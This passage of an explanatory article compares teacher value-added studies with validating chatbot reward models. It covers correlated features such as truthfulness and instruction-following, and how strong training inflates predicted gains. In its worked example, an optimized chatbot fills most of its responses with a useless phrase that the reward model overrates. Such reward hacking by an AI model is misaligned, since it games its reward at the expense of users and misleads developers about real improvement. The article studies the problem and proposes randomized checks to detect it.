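Combining different kinds of changes can instead inflate the correlation between scores and live results. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score predicts nothing within either group, yet the squared correlation across both is 0.81. This could happen if one group has both higher scores and better live results for some unrelated reason. Meta's adjusted prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with live results in a set of earlier experiments, some of which the team had used to develop it. That set mixes comparisons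 within and between tiers, so the figure may largely reflect differences between tiers.

Even a fairly good score can replace only some experiments. In one of his invented cases, the true squared correlation is 0.6, and a company accepts a 10% risk of being wrong about the direction of an effect. Without a live test, the company could release 14% of its changes and reject 6%, but it would have to test the other 80%.

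A correlation also doesn't measure forecast bias. Of these live studies, only the one by Han and colleagues allows even a rough estimate of the slope. A company that has already run the experiments could easily calculate the slope by regressing the live effects on the predicted ones.

### Where a response differs from a teacher

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that most responses occur only once, so a reward model has to learn the effects of features that many texts share, such as length or tone. The equivalent of a teacher is therefore a feature or a whole version of the chatbot.

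Features of an answer often occur together. If terse answers also tend to be more accurate, the logs may not show whether terseness or accuracy helped the user. This matters because training can make answers terser without making them more accurate. A school hiring a teacher does not have this problem, because it gets all her qualities together.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much this matters by training reward models on pairs of responses and varying the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data. They chose the preferred response in each pair with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters.

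| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation between the features was 0.63 in the original dataset. A developer who tested only on similar data would hardly notice the loss of accuracy, which is much larger when the features are less correlated. This loss occurs without any sorting of users, so the placebo test would not detect it. A lottery would detect it only if it included responses with unusual combinations of features.

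School records also measure students' starting points better than chat logs measure users'. Students take a common test every spring, whereas users bring different tasks and often never report whether an answer worked, and new users have no history. Earlier answers may also have affected a user's record, so controlling for that record can remove part of a response's real effect along with the sorting. These problems make the placebo test and controls for earlier outcomes weaker for chatbots than for teachers, so random assignment is more important.

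The biggest difference is that a district chooses among the teachers it has, while training creates new responses and favors those the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Favoring high scores does not always make forecast bias worse. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the true effects, the share of the predicted improvement that is real stays the same however strongly the developer optimizes. That share can shrink if the reward model occasionally makes errors much larger than a bell curve would predict.

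Suppose the true effects of responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the reward model is right about everything except one useless phrase, which it overrates by 0.5. At first, 1% of responses contain the phrase. The table shows results under the usual training objective, where a smaller penalty $\tau$ lets the chatbot move further from its starting point.

| Responses | Share containing the phrase | Predicted improvement | True improvement | Forecast bias |
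|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random before training | 1% | – | – | 10% |
| After weak training ($\tau = 1$) | 1.6% | 0.026 | 0.023 | 12% |
| After strong training ($\tau = 0.1$) | 60% | 0.52 | 0.23 | 57% |

A lottery run before training would show a forecast bias of 10%, about what the teacher studies found. After strong training, more than half of the predicted improvement does not occur, and most responses contain the useless phrase.

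Meta's classifier had a weakness of this kind, because its good average record came from a range of scores that later models fell outside. In the earlier experiments, it made 64 clear predictions about models from different tiers and got 57 right. But for the eight comparisons where it predicted the largest increases in engagement, it made seven clear predictions. None was right, and six had the wrong direction. In the next five experiments, all 22 of its predictions for models in different tiers were above the level that only the top tenth had reached before, and all 22 were wrong.

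A developer therefore has to repeat the lottery on the trained chatbot's own responses. Schultzberg makes a similar point about companies that release changes based on their scores alone. Such a company no longer measures the live effects of the changes that the score favors, so it cannot tell whether the score has stopped working. He recommends testing a random share of those changes in a live experiment. The equivalent for a reward model is to keep drawing responses at random in a small part of the traffic during training, and to stop optimizing when the slope falls.
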